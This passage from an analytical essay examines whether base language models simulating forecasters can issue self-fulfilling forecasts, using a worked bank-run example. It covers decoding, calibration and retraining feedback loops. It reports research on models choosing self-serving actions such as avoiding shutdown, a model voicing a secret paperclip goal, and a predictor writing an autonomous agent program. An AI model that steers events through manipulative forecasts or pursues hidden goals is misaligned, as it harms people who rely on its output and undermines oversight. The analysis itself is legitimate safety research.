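*‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs* predicts that future models will probably recognize when they are continuing model-written text, and may then imitate earlier models whose output was in their training data. In a long forecast this becomes more likely as the text goes on, because the model has written more and more of what it is continuing. (Later experiments test more directly what base models infer about their own use.)

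Whether an AI author steers events depends on how the training text portrays AIs. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training base models with 6.9 billion parameters on different collections of text. They prompted each model as an AI assistant and gave it a choice between two actions, one of which would serve many possible goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the self-serving action 45 percent of the time. Filtering out most text about AI lowered the rate to 31 percent, and instead adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9 percent.

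Choosing at random would give 50 percent, so the 45 percent on its own is weak evidence that training on ordinary web text leads a model to predict that AIs will scheme. The differences between the models are more informative, and they also appeared on a second set of questions for which the developers had written no matching documents, where the figures were 40, 22 and 6 percent. These results don't measure forecasting, but they make it plausible that a simulated AI forecaster's motives come from what people have written about AIs.

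Marks and colleagues started the private reasoning of the assistant Claude Opus 4 with a remark about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged that goal. The example shows that a model can take a motive from such writing, but the prompt had practically asked for a secret goal, so it doesn't show how often a model would supply one unprompted.

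### Selection on accuracy

A user who wants an accurate forecast might introduce the analyst with a list of past successes. Suppose that 10 percent of the authors who could have written the document steer events and are right 95 percent of the time. The other 90 percent only predict, and are right 70 percent of the time. The prompt lists ten forecasts, all of them correct. Multiplying each group's share by its chance of ten correct forecasts gives

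steering authors: 0.10 × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.0599
other authors: 0.90 × 0.70¹⁰ = 0.0254.

The steering authors' weight is therefore 0.0599 / (0.0599 + 0.0254), or about 70 percent. Each correct forecast multiplies the odds in their favour by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. After only five correct forecasts their weight would be 34 percent, and after twenty it would be 98 percent. A miss is six times as likely to come from the other group, so with nine right and one wrong, their weight would be only 22 percent.

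Nobody has to intend this. The user only wanted a good forecaster, and the model only adjusts the weight it gives each possible author to fit the prompt. Even the authors who gain from this don't need a plan. A sincere alarmist with trusting readers would also build an excellent record on banks like the one in the example, because publishing a forecast of 0.95 makes it come true.

The 70 percent figure assumes that nobody is that accurate without steering. Suppose that 10 percent of authors steer, another 10 percent predict equally well without steering, and both groups are right 95 percent of the time, while the remaining 80 percent of authors are right 70 percent of the time. After ten correct forecasts, each of the first two groups has a 42 percent probability. A longer list of correct forecasts would make the less accurate authors even less likely but would never distinguish the authors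 who steer from those who only predict well.

The subject of the forecasts can distinguish superb forecasters from those who steer outcomes. Steering doesn't help anyone predict rainfall, so a perfect record on the weather favours the superb forecasters. A perfect record on bank runs, share prices or resignations doesn't, because readers can make those forecasts come true. Selection on accuracy therefore favours steering forecasters most on subjects like these.

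How the list came about also matters. The model responds to the chance that an author would write this document, which can differ from the chance that the author has a perfect record, because almost any forecaster can list ten successes by leaving out the failures. If most forecasters in the training text do this, the list shifts the weights much less than the calculation suggests.

### Selection by decoding

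Decoding is the process of turning the model's probabilities into text. The simplest method, plain sampling, draws one token at a time at random according to those probabilities. Other methods generate many continuations and keep the most likely one, which can favour certain forecasts even if the probabilities the model gives to possible authors stay the same.

One of these is beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each of them, discards all but the most likely, and repeats. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (John Maxwell, 2019) describes a system that forecasts by working out a story of the future. The story includes a second predictor whose forecasts always seem to come true. In an example from the comments under the post, an important person asks the second predictor a question and acts on the answer. Beam search starts with a million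 versions of the story, each with a different answer. In some versions the answer turns out to be false, which is improbable for a predictor with that reputation, so the search discards them. The remaining versions contain forecasts that came true, some of them because the important person believed them.

The same comment thread has a version without beam search, in which the system repeatedly revises a single story to make it more plausible. The commenter came to doubt that this would always produce a self-fulfilling forecast, because changing the forecast to match the ending can make the ending a less believable reaction to the forecast. But stories with self-fulfilling forecasts would still be among the most plausible, so a good enough search should tend to find one.

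In the bank case, suppose a model is about to write a forecast and then a sentence saying whether the bank failed. It gives a forecast of 0.50 a probability of 40 percent, and forecasts of 0.05 and 0.95 a probability of 30 percent each. The reaction function then sets the probability that the bank fails. The most likely forecast is 0.50, but failure and survival are then equally likely, so each of those two stories has a probability of only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The story in which the analyst publishes 0.05 and the bank survives has a probability of 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, as does the story in which the analyst publishes 0.95 and the bank fails. A search for the single most likely story will therefore never return 0.50.

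A milder way to favour likely text is to lower the temperature. At temperature τ, the program raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. This works one token at a time, without looking ahead. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, instead raise the probability of the whole text to a power α, which favours tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations. In the bank story, the two methods have opposite effects:

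| Decoding method | Prints 0.05 | Prints 0.50 | Prints 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Temperature ¼ | 19% | 61% | 19% |
| Whole-text power, α = 4 | 40% | 20% | 40% |

*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) states the general rule that the whole-text method gives little probability to openings whose continuations are all uncertain. A forecast of 0.50 is such an opening if the outcome appears later in the text.

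Users have reason to prefer the whole-text method, because Karan and Du found that it raised base models' accuracy on mathematics, science and programming problems to about the level reinforcement learning achieves, and sometimes above it. Exact whole-text sampling is impractical because it requires adding up the probabilities of all possible texts. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, examined three approximations and found that, with realistic amounts of computing, all of them in effect keep the most likely candidates and discard the rest. One of them ran 64 candidates in parallel, and by the end these had only six distinct beginnings among them. Current methods therefore resemble the beam search in the 2019 discussion, though these experiments used problems with known answers rather than forecasts that people would act on.

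Decoding selects this way only if the generated text continues past the forecast to the outcome. If the bulletin ends with the number, a search for likely text returns the number that the weighted authors are most likely to print.

A likely story also needn't contain a correct forecast. Suppose the analyst predicts failure, the regulator steps in, and the bank survives, as it almost always does after a rescue. The forecast was wrong, but the story is very plausible, so the search would discard it only if the text had described the analyst as never wrong. Decoding by itself therefore favours forecasts with predictable consequences. When the prompt also describes the forecaster as accurate, decoding favours forecasts that come true.

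Averaging several samples causes a different problem. In the bank case, forecasts of 0.05 and 0.95 would each be correct once published. If half the samples give 0.05 and half give 0.95, the average is 0.50, which neither author would print, and publishing it gives the bank an even chance of failing. If 60 percent give 0.05 and 40 percent give 0.95, the average is 0.41, but publishing that makes the real chance of failure about 0.30.

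### The written forecast and the model probability

All of these numbers are written forecasts. A programmer can also look for a model probability that concerns the event itself. For example, the programmer can give the model the bulletin, followed by the start of a later news item such as "By the end of the month, the bank had", and compare the probabilities of "failed" and "survived". This measures how likely later text is to report the failure.

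With a well-fitted model and faithful news reports, the written forecast equals the model's probability of failure when the forecast is a fixed point. After a bulletin that says 0.95, the model gives a probability of 0.95 to a report that the bank failed. The two differ when the simulated forecaster prints something else. After the unaware analyst's 0.10, the model's probability is 0.05. With the milder reaction function f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p, the score-maximizing analyst prints 0, and the model's probability is 0.20. Hubinger and colleagues make the related point that a forecast a model chooses in order to manipulate events need not match anything the model believes.

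The programmer can also ask before the bulletin gives any number. The model probability is then an average over the forecasts that might appear. In the four-analyst table, the weights after the added sentence give an 87 percent chance of a forecast that calms the depositors and a 13 percent chance of one that starts a run. The average is 0.87 × 0.05 + 0.13 × 0.95, or about 0.17, which none of the four analysts would print.

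News reports don't always reflect how often events happen, though. Suppose newspapers report every bank failure but only one in ten survivals. For a bank with a 5 percent chance of failing, 34 percent of the reports that mention its fate will say that it failed, and a perfect model of newspaper text will reproduce that 34 percent. For this reason, *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) warns against treating the probability of a text as the probability of the event it describes. It cites a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

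Wagner and Abend recommend having the model state a probability in its text. This avoids the reporting bias caused by what newspapers leave out, but a base model states probabilities in the voice of a simulated forecaster, who may have reasons to skew the number. Using the model probability instead avoids the effect of the forecaster's motives but is subject to the reporting bias. Neither method is reliable in general, and a large gap between the two probabilities is a reason to look at who the simulated forecaster might be.

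There is some evidence that probabilities from base models are informative. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question and grouped the ones that meant the same thing. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. When about 70 percent of a base model's samples gave the same answer, that answer was right about 70 percent of the time. Instruction training with reinforcement learning broke this match, and so did having the model reason step by step before answering. The effect of step-by-step reasoning matters for forecasts because a simulated analyst may argue for a page before giving a number. The questions had settled answers that no reader could change, so the study doesn't test whether the match holds when publishing a forecast affects the event.

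Some probabilities computed from tokens don't measure how likely the event is. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compares the confidence a model states on a scale from 1 to 10 with the average probability of the tokens in its answer. The token average measures how predictable the wording was. If nearly every analyst in a certain position would write "95 percent", those words get a high probability whether or not the bank is in danger.

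Publishing a model probability can also affect whether the event happens. If the programmer prints the 0.17 in the bulletin, it reassures the depositors, and the bank's chance of failure falls to 0.05.

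## The argument that the model only depicts the forecaster

A base model that continues a short seller's bulletin will often print 0.95. On the simulator view, the short seller is trying to bring the bank down, and the model isn't. In *Simulators*, janus compares a language model to the laws of physics. The same laws apply to a student who passes an exam and to one who fails it, and the result reflects the student's knowledge rather than a property of the laws. janus argues that the aims in a generated text likewise belong to its characters, and that the model is only the rule by which the text continues.

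### From training to motive

Behind the comparison is an argument about how developers train base models. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. During training, a base model's predictions can't change the text it has to predict, and nobody scores the consequences of its output.
2. Training gives a model an aim of its own only if pursuing that aim improves the model's training score.
3. A model can predict an agent's behaviour without sharing the agent's aim, whatever that aim is.
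4. When a forecast in generated text steers an event, the author whom the text implies fully accounts for the choice of number.

It follows that a base model has no motive of its own for steering the event, even when it writes an influence-optimized forecast.

Developers train some other systems on output that the systems choose themselves, and such a system can learn to avoid what it does badly. In a generative adversarial network, one program makes pictures and another is trained to tell them from real ones. janus describes a network that drew anime characters only in poses that hid their hands. Hands are hard to draw convincingly, and the program could do better by avoiding them because it chose the poses. A base model in training can't avoid the hard parts of a text, because the author has already written it.

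A base model prepares for later words in one sense. While processing an early word, it computes intermediate results that it can reuse later, and training rewards it for computing useful ones. This improves the model's predictions of later words but doesn't make the words themselves easier to predict.

janus's name for the claim that a predictor can depict any aim is the prediction orthogonality thesis. It combines an older claim from AI theory, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, with the assumption that agents are predictable. The depicted agent can also pursue its goal with any degree of skill, up to a limit that depends on the model's own ability. A better model therefore doesn't have to depict better agents. If it continues the diary of a hopeless investor, it makes more lifelike mistakes.

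The model can write a short seller and a bank director with opposite aims in the same text. It will also write the paragraph in which the short seller's plan collapses, because ambitious villains often fail in stories. A model that shared the short seller's aim would have a reason to leave that paragraph out.

The way the model is trained counts against one rival view, that the model is an agent whose single goal is to predict text well. janus points out that such an agent would try to make future text more predictable, improve its own abilities and avoid a shutdown that would end its predicting. Training on a fixed collection of text doesn't reward any of these behaviors.

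### Telling the author's aim from the model's own

The simulator reply and its rivals lead to different expectations about what a model will write when the prompt changes.

| Prompt | If only the author has an aim | If the model has an aim of its own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A short seller replaces a friend of the bank | The forecast moves from 0.05 to 0.95 | Both forecasts lean towards the outcome the model prefers |
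| The questions are about unrelated events | The direction varies with the author | The forecasts lean towards the same kind of outcome |
| One outcome would make later events easier to predict | No general lean towards that outcome | A lean towards it, if the model's aim is accuracy |
| The analyst is a statistician who reports the undisturbed chance | The steering stops | Some steering remains |

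A model's own aim could affect its forecasts without overriding the author. Suppose real friends of the bank would print 0.95 in 5 percent of their bulletins, and real short sellers in 90 percent. Suppose also that the model has a slight preference for banks to fail, which doubles the odds that it prints 0.95. It will then print 0.95 in 9.5 percent of the friends' bulletins and 94.7 percent of the short sellers'. The forecast still follows the author, and somebody who tried only these two prompts would probably miss the preference. To find it, they would need to know how often real authors print each figure and see the same doubling across many questions.

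It is also possible to mistake the simulated forecasters' bias for the model's own aim. If real central bankers shade their inflation forecasts towards the target, a model that simulates them faithfully will do the same on every question about inflation. A shared direction is evidence of the model's own aim only if it remains when the model simulates different forecasters.

Replacing the named analyst doesn't always change the implied author. Marks and colleagues point out that a generated story can move toward an outcome none of its characters intends, because of its implied author or its plot. If the bulletin reads like the first chapter of a thriller about a bank, the model may have even a sober supervisor publish a forecast of 0.95 because the plot needs a bank run. Changing the analyst wouldn't remove this steering, but a prompt that didn't read like a thriller would.

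*Agents vs predictors concrete differentiating factors* proposes giving the model information about the kind of author it may be depicting. Its example is AI systems that conceal their goals, but the same test would work for analysts. If the prompt includes convincing evidence that most short sellers who write for this column now publish honest forecasts, a model that predicts short sellers should print 0.95 less often, while a model that prefers failed banks has no reason to change. The test works only if the model accepts the evidence, and it is better for comparing models than for judging one, since an agent can also learn something useful from how others behave.

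Repeated sampling can also help distinguish a predictor from an agent with a settled aim. A predictor draws on all the authors who fit the prompt, so with the weights from the four-analyst table it prints 0.95 in about 13 of every 100 bulletins. Even an author with a weight of only 1 percent has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 300 samples. An agent with a settled aim should print much the same number every time. But a model that concealed its aim could imitate the whole mixture, and Hubinger and colleagues warn that behavioural tests can't rule this out.

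Hubinger and colleagues suggest a test for whether a model favours predictable outcomes. The tester tells the model that its readers will try to follow its answer, then asks which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. A model that favours self-fulfilling answers should name simple experiments. The tester then repeats the question but says the readers will ignore the answer. If the preference for simple experiments disappears, either the model or the author it depicts was taking the answer's influence on readers into account.

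Marks and colleagues ran a test that bears on the model's own preferences. In their prompt, a user tells an AI assistant that a coin toss will decide its task. Heads means calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The prompt ends just before the user reports the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with heads 88 percent of the time and tails 1 percent. That word is part of the user's message, so the assistant's preferences seem to have affected text outside its own replies.

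The lean appeared across many versions of the prompt, but the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't show it, which is what the simulator reply predicts. This gives the reply only limited support, because a coin toss in a chat isn't a forecast that people act on, and the test covered only preferences about tasks.

### What training on old text leaves open

The argument's weakest premise is that a model acquires an aim only if the aim improves its training score. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a model's predictions have never influenced the historical text it learns from, so training gives it no incentive to account for their influence. But the text also contains no case in which the model's prediction should have changed events and didn't, so training gives it no incentive to ignore that influence either.

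A model might learn either of two rules. The first is to write what the author would have written. The second is the same, except that when people are going to act on the model's text, the model chooses the number that makes events easiest to predict. This exception never applies to historical documents, so both rules produce the same probabilities and get the same score on them. How the model generalizes beyond its training determines which rule it follows when a publisher prints its bulletin.

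There is some reason to expect the rule without the exception, since it is shorter and training tends to favour simple solutions. Hubinger and colleagues also argue that prediction is an unusually simple goal for a model that already understands the world, much simpler than satisfying human preferences. They think this makes training less likely to produce a model that has some other goal and predicts well only as a means to it. They add that, at least at first, a model's knowledge of its own situation does little to help it predict web text.

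These arguments make the exception less likely but don't rule it out. The training text also includes examples of the reasoning the exception would require, in which people, and probably older models, work out what effect their own forecasts will have.

What counts as a correct prediction is unclear once the model writes the bulletin itself. In training, the next word was the one the author had written, but in the bulletin the program samples it from the model. The model could still estimate what an analyst would have written. If it instead estimates what will appear in the document, any number is correct as long as the model prints it.

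The four-analyst mixture prints 0.05 in 60 percent of bulletins, 0.10 in 27 percent and 0.95 in 13 percent. A model that assigns these probabilities and samples from them has an average penalty on the number of

−(0.60 ln 0.60 + 0.27 ln 0.27 + 0.13 ln 0.13) ≈ 0.93.

A model that always printed 0.95, or always printed 0.05, would reduce this penalty to zero. So a model that aimed to keep its own penalties low would gain by making its text monotonous, while one that only depicts analysts should vary as much as the analysts do.

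A forecaster that aims to be accurate about events would also favour predictable outcomes, as the score-maximizing forecaster does. Hubinger and colleagues worry that this preference could extend to outcomes in which people die, because dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

A capable model could find a self-fulfilling forecast without having seen one in training. Anyone who understands how depositors behave can work out that a forecast of 0.95 would come true, and a model needs that understanding to depict a competent analyst. Being able to identify such a forecast isn't a reason to issue it, so this doesn't refute the simulator reply. But it means a model that had learned the rule with the exception could follow it competently the first time a publisher printed one of its forecasts.

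### A model that doesn't single itself out

John Maxwell gives a reason to expect harmless generalization even from a system that has information about forecasting machines. He thinks such a system will by default be a dualist about itself, meaning it processes information about itself like information about anything else. Its model of the world may include a machine that writes bank bulletins, but nothing identifies that machine as the system itself. Similarly, an aspiring neuroscientist doesn't learn how brains work just by having one.

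On this view, finding a self-fulfilling forecast takes the extra step of checking whether a forecast would still be true once published. Maxwell's example is a stock analyst who plans to write that a company will still be overvalued in a month. The analyst realizes that the column would make investors sell, and looks for something else to write that would remain true after publication. A plain predictor doesn't run this check. It computes an answer from its inputs, and the answer can't be one of those inputs because it doesn't exist yet.

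This describes a single prediction better than a page of generated text. A base model receives its own earlier words as input, so a simulated analyst can draft a figure, consider how depositors would react and revise it. Maxwell offers no guarantees for a system that uses observations of its own predicting while still making a prediction. Even so, the depicted analyst makes the check in this example, and does so in the text.

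Critics of the dualist view reply that training favours compact models. A model that has to represent itself would need two copies of its prediction method, one to make predictions and one as part of its picture of the world. Merging them would save space and give the model something like a self. Maxwell answers that a model needn't recognize its own machinery as part of the world, just as a file-compression program isn't especially good at compressing its own source code. Neither side has shown which happens in large models.

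A harder case for the simulator reply arises even if the model has no self. Suppose a model has learned from its training text that AI columnists always choose the most harmful self-fulfilling forecast. When it continues an AI columnist's bulletin, it predicts that the columnist would print 0.95, so it outputs 0.95. The depositors run and the forecast comes true, which also confirms what the model had learned about AI columnists.

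The model in this example has no aim of harming the bank, so the case fits the simulator reply. But the same harm would recur on unrelated questions whenever the model inferred an AI author, and an observer could easily mistake this for the model's own aim. To tell the difference, the observer would have to try prompts that make a human author more likely and see whether the harmful forecasts stop.

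### When forecasts return as training text

The simulator reply also assumes that a model's output never affects the text it learns from. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) question how long this will remain true. They draw on active inference, a theory from cognitive science and neuroscience in which a system can reduce its prediction errors either by revising its expectations or by changing the world to match them. They conclude that language models fit this theory except for lacking a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the results. They expect that the loop may soon close, which could make models more self-aware and give them a drive to reduce prediction errors by changing the world.

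A model's output can help create the text that trains a later model to produce the same output, even if nobody plans this. Suppose a model explains a formula well, and people repeat the explanation in articles and papers. Developers then train the next model on those articles. If that model can produce the same explanation, it predicts the articles well, and training strengthens whatever produced the explanation.

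A simple calculation shows how such a loop can steer events. Suppose a column says each month either that a bank will fail or that it will survive. If it says "fail", the bank always fails. If it says "survive", the bank survives 99 percent of the time. The model that writes the column treats its forecasts as having no influence, and says "fail" as often as banks have failed in its training record. If it says "fail" with probability q, the share of banks that fail is

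q + 0.01 (1 − q),

which is slightly more than q. Suppose the developer retrains the model on each new record, and q starts at 0.5. After 100 rounds q is 0.82, and after 500 it is 0.997. Almost every bank now fails, although the model has no preference for failure and doesn't represent its own influence at all.

The drift occurs because a forecast of "fail" is slightly more likely than the other forecast to make itself true. If both forecasts always came true, q would stay at 0.5, even if bank failures made the rest of the news much easier to predict. So this kind of loop doesn't favor an outcome just because it makes the world more predictable. Still, retraining can produce a lean towards one outcome across many forecasts, so such a lean isn't by itself evidence of a motive.

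Kulveit and colleagues describe a stronger effect, in which models come to act on the world to reduce their errors. This is least likely for a base model that developers train once on a fixed collection of text, because the model never learns from reactions to its own bulletins, and only its successors might. The objection is much more serious for a system that developers keep updating on the outcomes of its own published forecasts, because the first premise is false for such a system.

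The premises are plausible for a base model trained once, and the main doubt is about how the model generalizes to text that people will act on. If the premises hold, the simulator reply establishes that the model itself doesn't prefer a failed bank to a sound one. The kind of author the prompt made likely explains why the bulletin gives a forecast of 0.95. The premises don't establish whether the forecast's effects are any different, because none of them concerns what depositors do after reading it.

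## The argument that a simulated forecaster's output is still the system's output

When a base model writes the bulletin in a short seller's voice, depositors see the same page that a real short seller could have written. The same-output argument starts from this and has four premises:

1. The model writes what the depicted forecaster would write.
2. The depicted forecaster chooses reports for their effects.
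3. Somebody releases the report to readers.
4. For a given report and given readers, the outcome doesn't depend on what produced the report.

It follows that the model's text steers events as the forecaster's own text would, whether or not the model has an aim. The fourth premise can be written as

P(outcome | do(report), readers, source) = P(outcome | do(report), readers).

In the study of causation, do(report) means that somebody sets the report to a certain figure, rather than just learning that it came out that way.

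Without the "do", the equation would often be false. Suppose that one bank in ten will fail and the others will survive, whatever anyone prints. An analyst who has seen the books prints 0.95 only for the banks that will fail. A model that hasn't seen them prints 0.95 for banks at random. Every bank the analyst gives 0.95 fails, but only one in ten of those the model gives 0.95 do, although neither forecast affects any bank. The fourth premise is about what would happen if an editor picked a bank at random and printed 0.95 about it. The chance of failure would then be 0.10 whether the analyst or the model had drafted the text.

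The source still has a large effect on which reports appear. For the bank in the running example,

P(failure | source) = Σ P(report | source) × P(failure | do(report), readers),

where the sum runs over all the reports the source might print. Take a short seller who prints 0.95 in 90 percent of bulletins and 0.05 in the rest. The chance of failure is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.86. For a friend of the bank who prints 0.95 in only 5 percent of bulletins, it is about 0.10. For a program that picks any number between 0 and 1 at random, it is 0.50. All three sources can start a run, and a forecast of 0.95 is equally dangerous from each of them. The short seller's motive only makes that forecast more frequent. A model that prints 0.95 as often as the short seller does will bring down as many banks.

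### Effective output without a motive

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) makes a similar argument about any text that is effective for achieving a goal. The essay describes a hypothetical text predictor that is very capable but has no wants, no memory between runs and no reason from its training to acquire resources. A user asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way, and it prints a short program. The program prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs whatever code it returns.

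This program has a goal and a routine for pursuing it, so it is a simple agent, although the model that wrote it isn't one. To write it, the model only had to know that such tools exist and that the helpful assistant it was depicting would think of using them. If the user runs the program, it might crash or place many orders. It might also grow into a large collection of programs that improve one another and pursue paperclips regardless of the consequences. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from how good the answer is at its task and can be explained without a hidden motive.

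A simulated short seller's 0.95 is a small example of the same thing. The model outputs it because a competent short seller would, and it works for the reason such a seller would have chosen it. Hubinger and colleagues expect a pure predictor to take no drastic action of its own, but they make an exception for one that is predicting an agent who would. They say trusting such a predictor would be unwise, as would trusting a person doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence. For most of their analysis, they assume that merely looking at a model's prediction of what such a superintelligence would write is always fatal.

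Veedrac's general claim is more contested than the bank case. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the essay objects that it treats agency and the power to optimize as independent, which the commenter considers false on any reasonable definition of the two, and that it presents an intuition as an argument. This is a fair complaint about the essay's long story, in which a swarm of programs has to turn into an agent. It has little force against the bank case, because depositors can start a run over a single number in a newspaper however agency is defined.

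The essay also has another ending, in which the user reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac notes that this would be much harder if an intelligent agent were working to get the program run. A real short seller whose column the editor had turned down would telephone, offer it for nothing or take it to another paper. A base model whose text stops at the number does none of this. A motive can therefore affect whether anyone releases the report, even if it makes no difference after release. (A simulated author might write a covering note that urges the editor to publish. The editor is then a reader of that note, and the same-output argument applies to it too.)

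### What readers know about the source

The fourth premise fails if readers know and care what produced the forecast. A forecast can fulfil itself only if somebody finds it credible enough to use. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, call whatever makes people willing to use a forecast its credentials. Good evidence can be a credential, but so can the forecaster's reputation, other people's reliance on the forecast, or the lack of an alternative.

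Suppose the bulletin carries a notice that an AI wrote it, and depositors therefore move only halfway from the undisturbed 0.10 towards the printed forecast. They then react to 0.95 as they would to 0.525 from a trusted analyst, and the chance of failure is about 0.56. A forecast of 1 would raise it only to 0.61. The notice could have the opposite effect if the AI had an excellent public record and depositors believed its forecasts more readily than a person's.

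This objection concerns only the label, though, not the motive. Counting the label as part of the report repairs the premise, because do(report) then fixes the notice as well as the number. A human short seller's forecast gets the same discount as the model's if it is published under an "AI-generated" notice, and the model's forecast gets no discount if its publisher omits the notice.

Some readers will also act on a forecast they don't trust. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a fall in the stock market and causes it, because people sell in response to the prediction. Everyone would be better off if prices rose, but each person who hears the forecast is still better off selling. Similarly, a depositor who knows that the bulletin's analyst is imaginary and has never seen the bank's accounts may still have good reason to withdraw if other depositors are likely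 to. King and Mertens point out that the use of a forecast can also be completely automatic. A lender's software that cuts off credit when the forecast reaches 0.5 will do so regardless of whose name is in the byline.

A source may affect the bank in ways other than through the report. A real short seller borrows shares and sells them, which can push down the price and alarm depositors before the column appears. A model simulating the short seller does not sell any shares. So the fourth premise supports comparing the model's column with the short seller's column, but the short seller's whole campaign could do more damage than either column.

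### How good the imitation has to be

A base model can't simulate a forecaster who predicts depositors' reactions more accurately than the model itself can. If the model predicts those reactions wrongly, the short seller it simulates will publish the wrong number, and the first premise will be false.

How much an error in the forecast matters depends on the slope of the reaction function near the intended forecast. An error of e changes the chance of failure by about f′(p) × e. The bank's curve is flat around 0.95, so a simulated short seller who prints 0.75 by mistake still raises the chance of failure to 0.95. The curve is steep around 0.40, which is the forecast intended by an adviser who wants depositors worried enough to demand reforms but not enough to run. A forecast of 0.40 gives a 0.275 chance of failure. If the model makes the adviser print 0.30 instead, the chance falls to 0.05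 and nobody demands reforms. If the adviser prints 0.50, the chance rises to 0.50.

When readers overreact, even a crude imitation can push events to an extreme, and only moderate outcomes take skill. The objection is therefore weaker for extreme outcomes, where it would be most reassuring. A clumsy imitation can also do harm when it misses its target. If a simulated friend of the bank ought to print 0.05 and the model makes it print 0.50, the forecast serves no one's purpose but still gives the bank an even chance of failing.

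Veedrac's program contains a different kind of mistake. It calls the model with a made-up command, because nothing in the prompt showed how the user's computer ran the model. A skilled programmer might write the same code on a machine where that command worked. Similarly, a simulated forecaster can write skilfully for readers who don't exist if nothing in the prompt shows who the real readers are.

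### Imagined readers and real readers

The simulated analyst takes account of the readers that the prompt describes or implies. These might be nervous depositors in a small town in 2009, while the real readers are a software team in another country. The same-output argument does not show that the two groups match. Models may be able to infer who will really read their output, and experiments could test this, but we can work out the effects of a match or a mismatch without knowing how often either occurs.

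In every row below, the simulated analyst prints 0.95. The last column gives the forecast's expected squared-error loss.

| Whom the analyst writes for | Who actually reads | Real chance of failure | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depositors | The same kind of depositors | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Depositors | Nobody who can affect the bank | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Depositors | Only some of the depositors | 0.44 | 0.51 |
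| Depositors | A regulator who rescues threatened banks | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| A regulator who rescues threatened banks | Depositors | 0.95 | 0.05 |

If the real readers match the imagined ones, the forecast brings about the failure. About 95 out of 100 such banks fail, compared with 10 if nobody publishes anything, so at least 85 of the failures would not have happened without the column. King and Mertens call a forecast transformative when it changes the outcome in this way. Up to 10 of the banks that fail would have failed anyway. If a run set off by the column caused their failure, King and Mertens still count the forecast as self-fulfilling, but call it operative.

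If nobody relevant reads the column, the chance of failure stays at 0.10 and the forecast is merely wrong, by 0.85. King and Mertens write that "without employment, a prediction is inert," but they count a program storing a figure for use in a later calculation as employment. A forecast can therefore be employed even if no person ever sees it.

A partial match raises the chance of failure by less than a full match would. The third row assumes the column reaches enough depositors to move that chance 40 percent of the way from 0.10 to 0.95, which gives 0.44.

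The effect can also be the reverse of what the simulated analyst intends. In the fourth row, the short seller's 0.95 reaches a regulator, who steps in, and the bank ends up safer than if the model had written nothing. King and Mertens describe the same pattern in policing, where extra patrols at a predicted trouble spot can drive crime away and make the prediction false. The fifth row is more worrying because it shows that simulating a well-meaning forecaster doesn't prevent harm if the forecast was meant for different readers. The simulated analyst wants to save the bank, believes that only the regulator reads the column, and prints 0.95 to prompt a rescue. The actual readers are depositors, who respond by starting a run on the bank.

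The losses in the table are lowest in the two rows where the column destroys the bank and highest where it does nothing or does good, which is a problem for a publisher who checks forecasts against events. King and Mertens make the general point that a self-fulfilling forecast produces no error signal, so nobody has an obvious reason to look for the mistake behind it. A publisher who kept only the prompts with good track records would tend to discard the mismatches and keep the forecasts that steer events.

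Hubinger and colleagues raise the question of mismatch when they consider asking a model only about the past. They worry that the model would still know that somebody later built it, and might slant its predictions to fit that fact. They call this potentially acceptable, because the resulting forecasts might be self-fulfilling only in worlds other than ours. But they warn that a model that can make self-fulfilling forecasts across many worlds could still be quite dangerous.

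The bank case illustrates such a forecast. Suppose the simulated short seller doesn't know whether the readers include a regulator who rescues any bank with a forecast of 0.5 or more. Printing 0.95 leads to a 0.95 chance of failure without the regulator but only 0.05 with one. Printing 0.49 stays just below the threshold, so the chance of failure is about 0.48 in both cases and the forecast is very nearly correct. If the regulator is more than about 53 percent likely to be there, more banks fail on average if the short seller prints 0.49 than if it prints 0.95.

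A simulated forecaster can affect a model's real readers even if the model doesn't know who they are. The forecaster only has to be unsure who is reading and choose a number that would have the intended effect on most audiences. Human columnists usually know their readers and have little need to write this way, but a depicted AI forecaster would have more reason to, because strangers consult it for purposes it doesn't know.

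### Who makes the forecast

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that the system issues a forecast, by arguing that nobody has really said anything. The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished what a speaker does in saying something from its effect on the hearer. *Doing Things With Words*, an essay that applies Austin to AI, uses the example "the bull is about to charge". A speaker who says this may be giving a warning, which is separate from the alarm the hearer feels. A parrot that had learned the sentence would not be warning anyone, but walkers in the field would still run when they heard it.

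A base model is a poor candidate for the asserter of the 95 percent. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI Assertion* that an asserter's output must have the function of describing things, and that the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it for getting them wrong. They conclude that language models without further training fail the first requirement. Williams and Bayne (2024) report in *Chatting with Bots* that, on Butlin and Viebahn's view, the output of such a model may function merely to be statistically probable.

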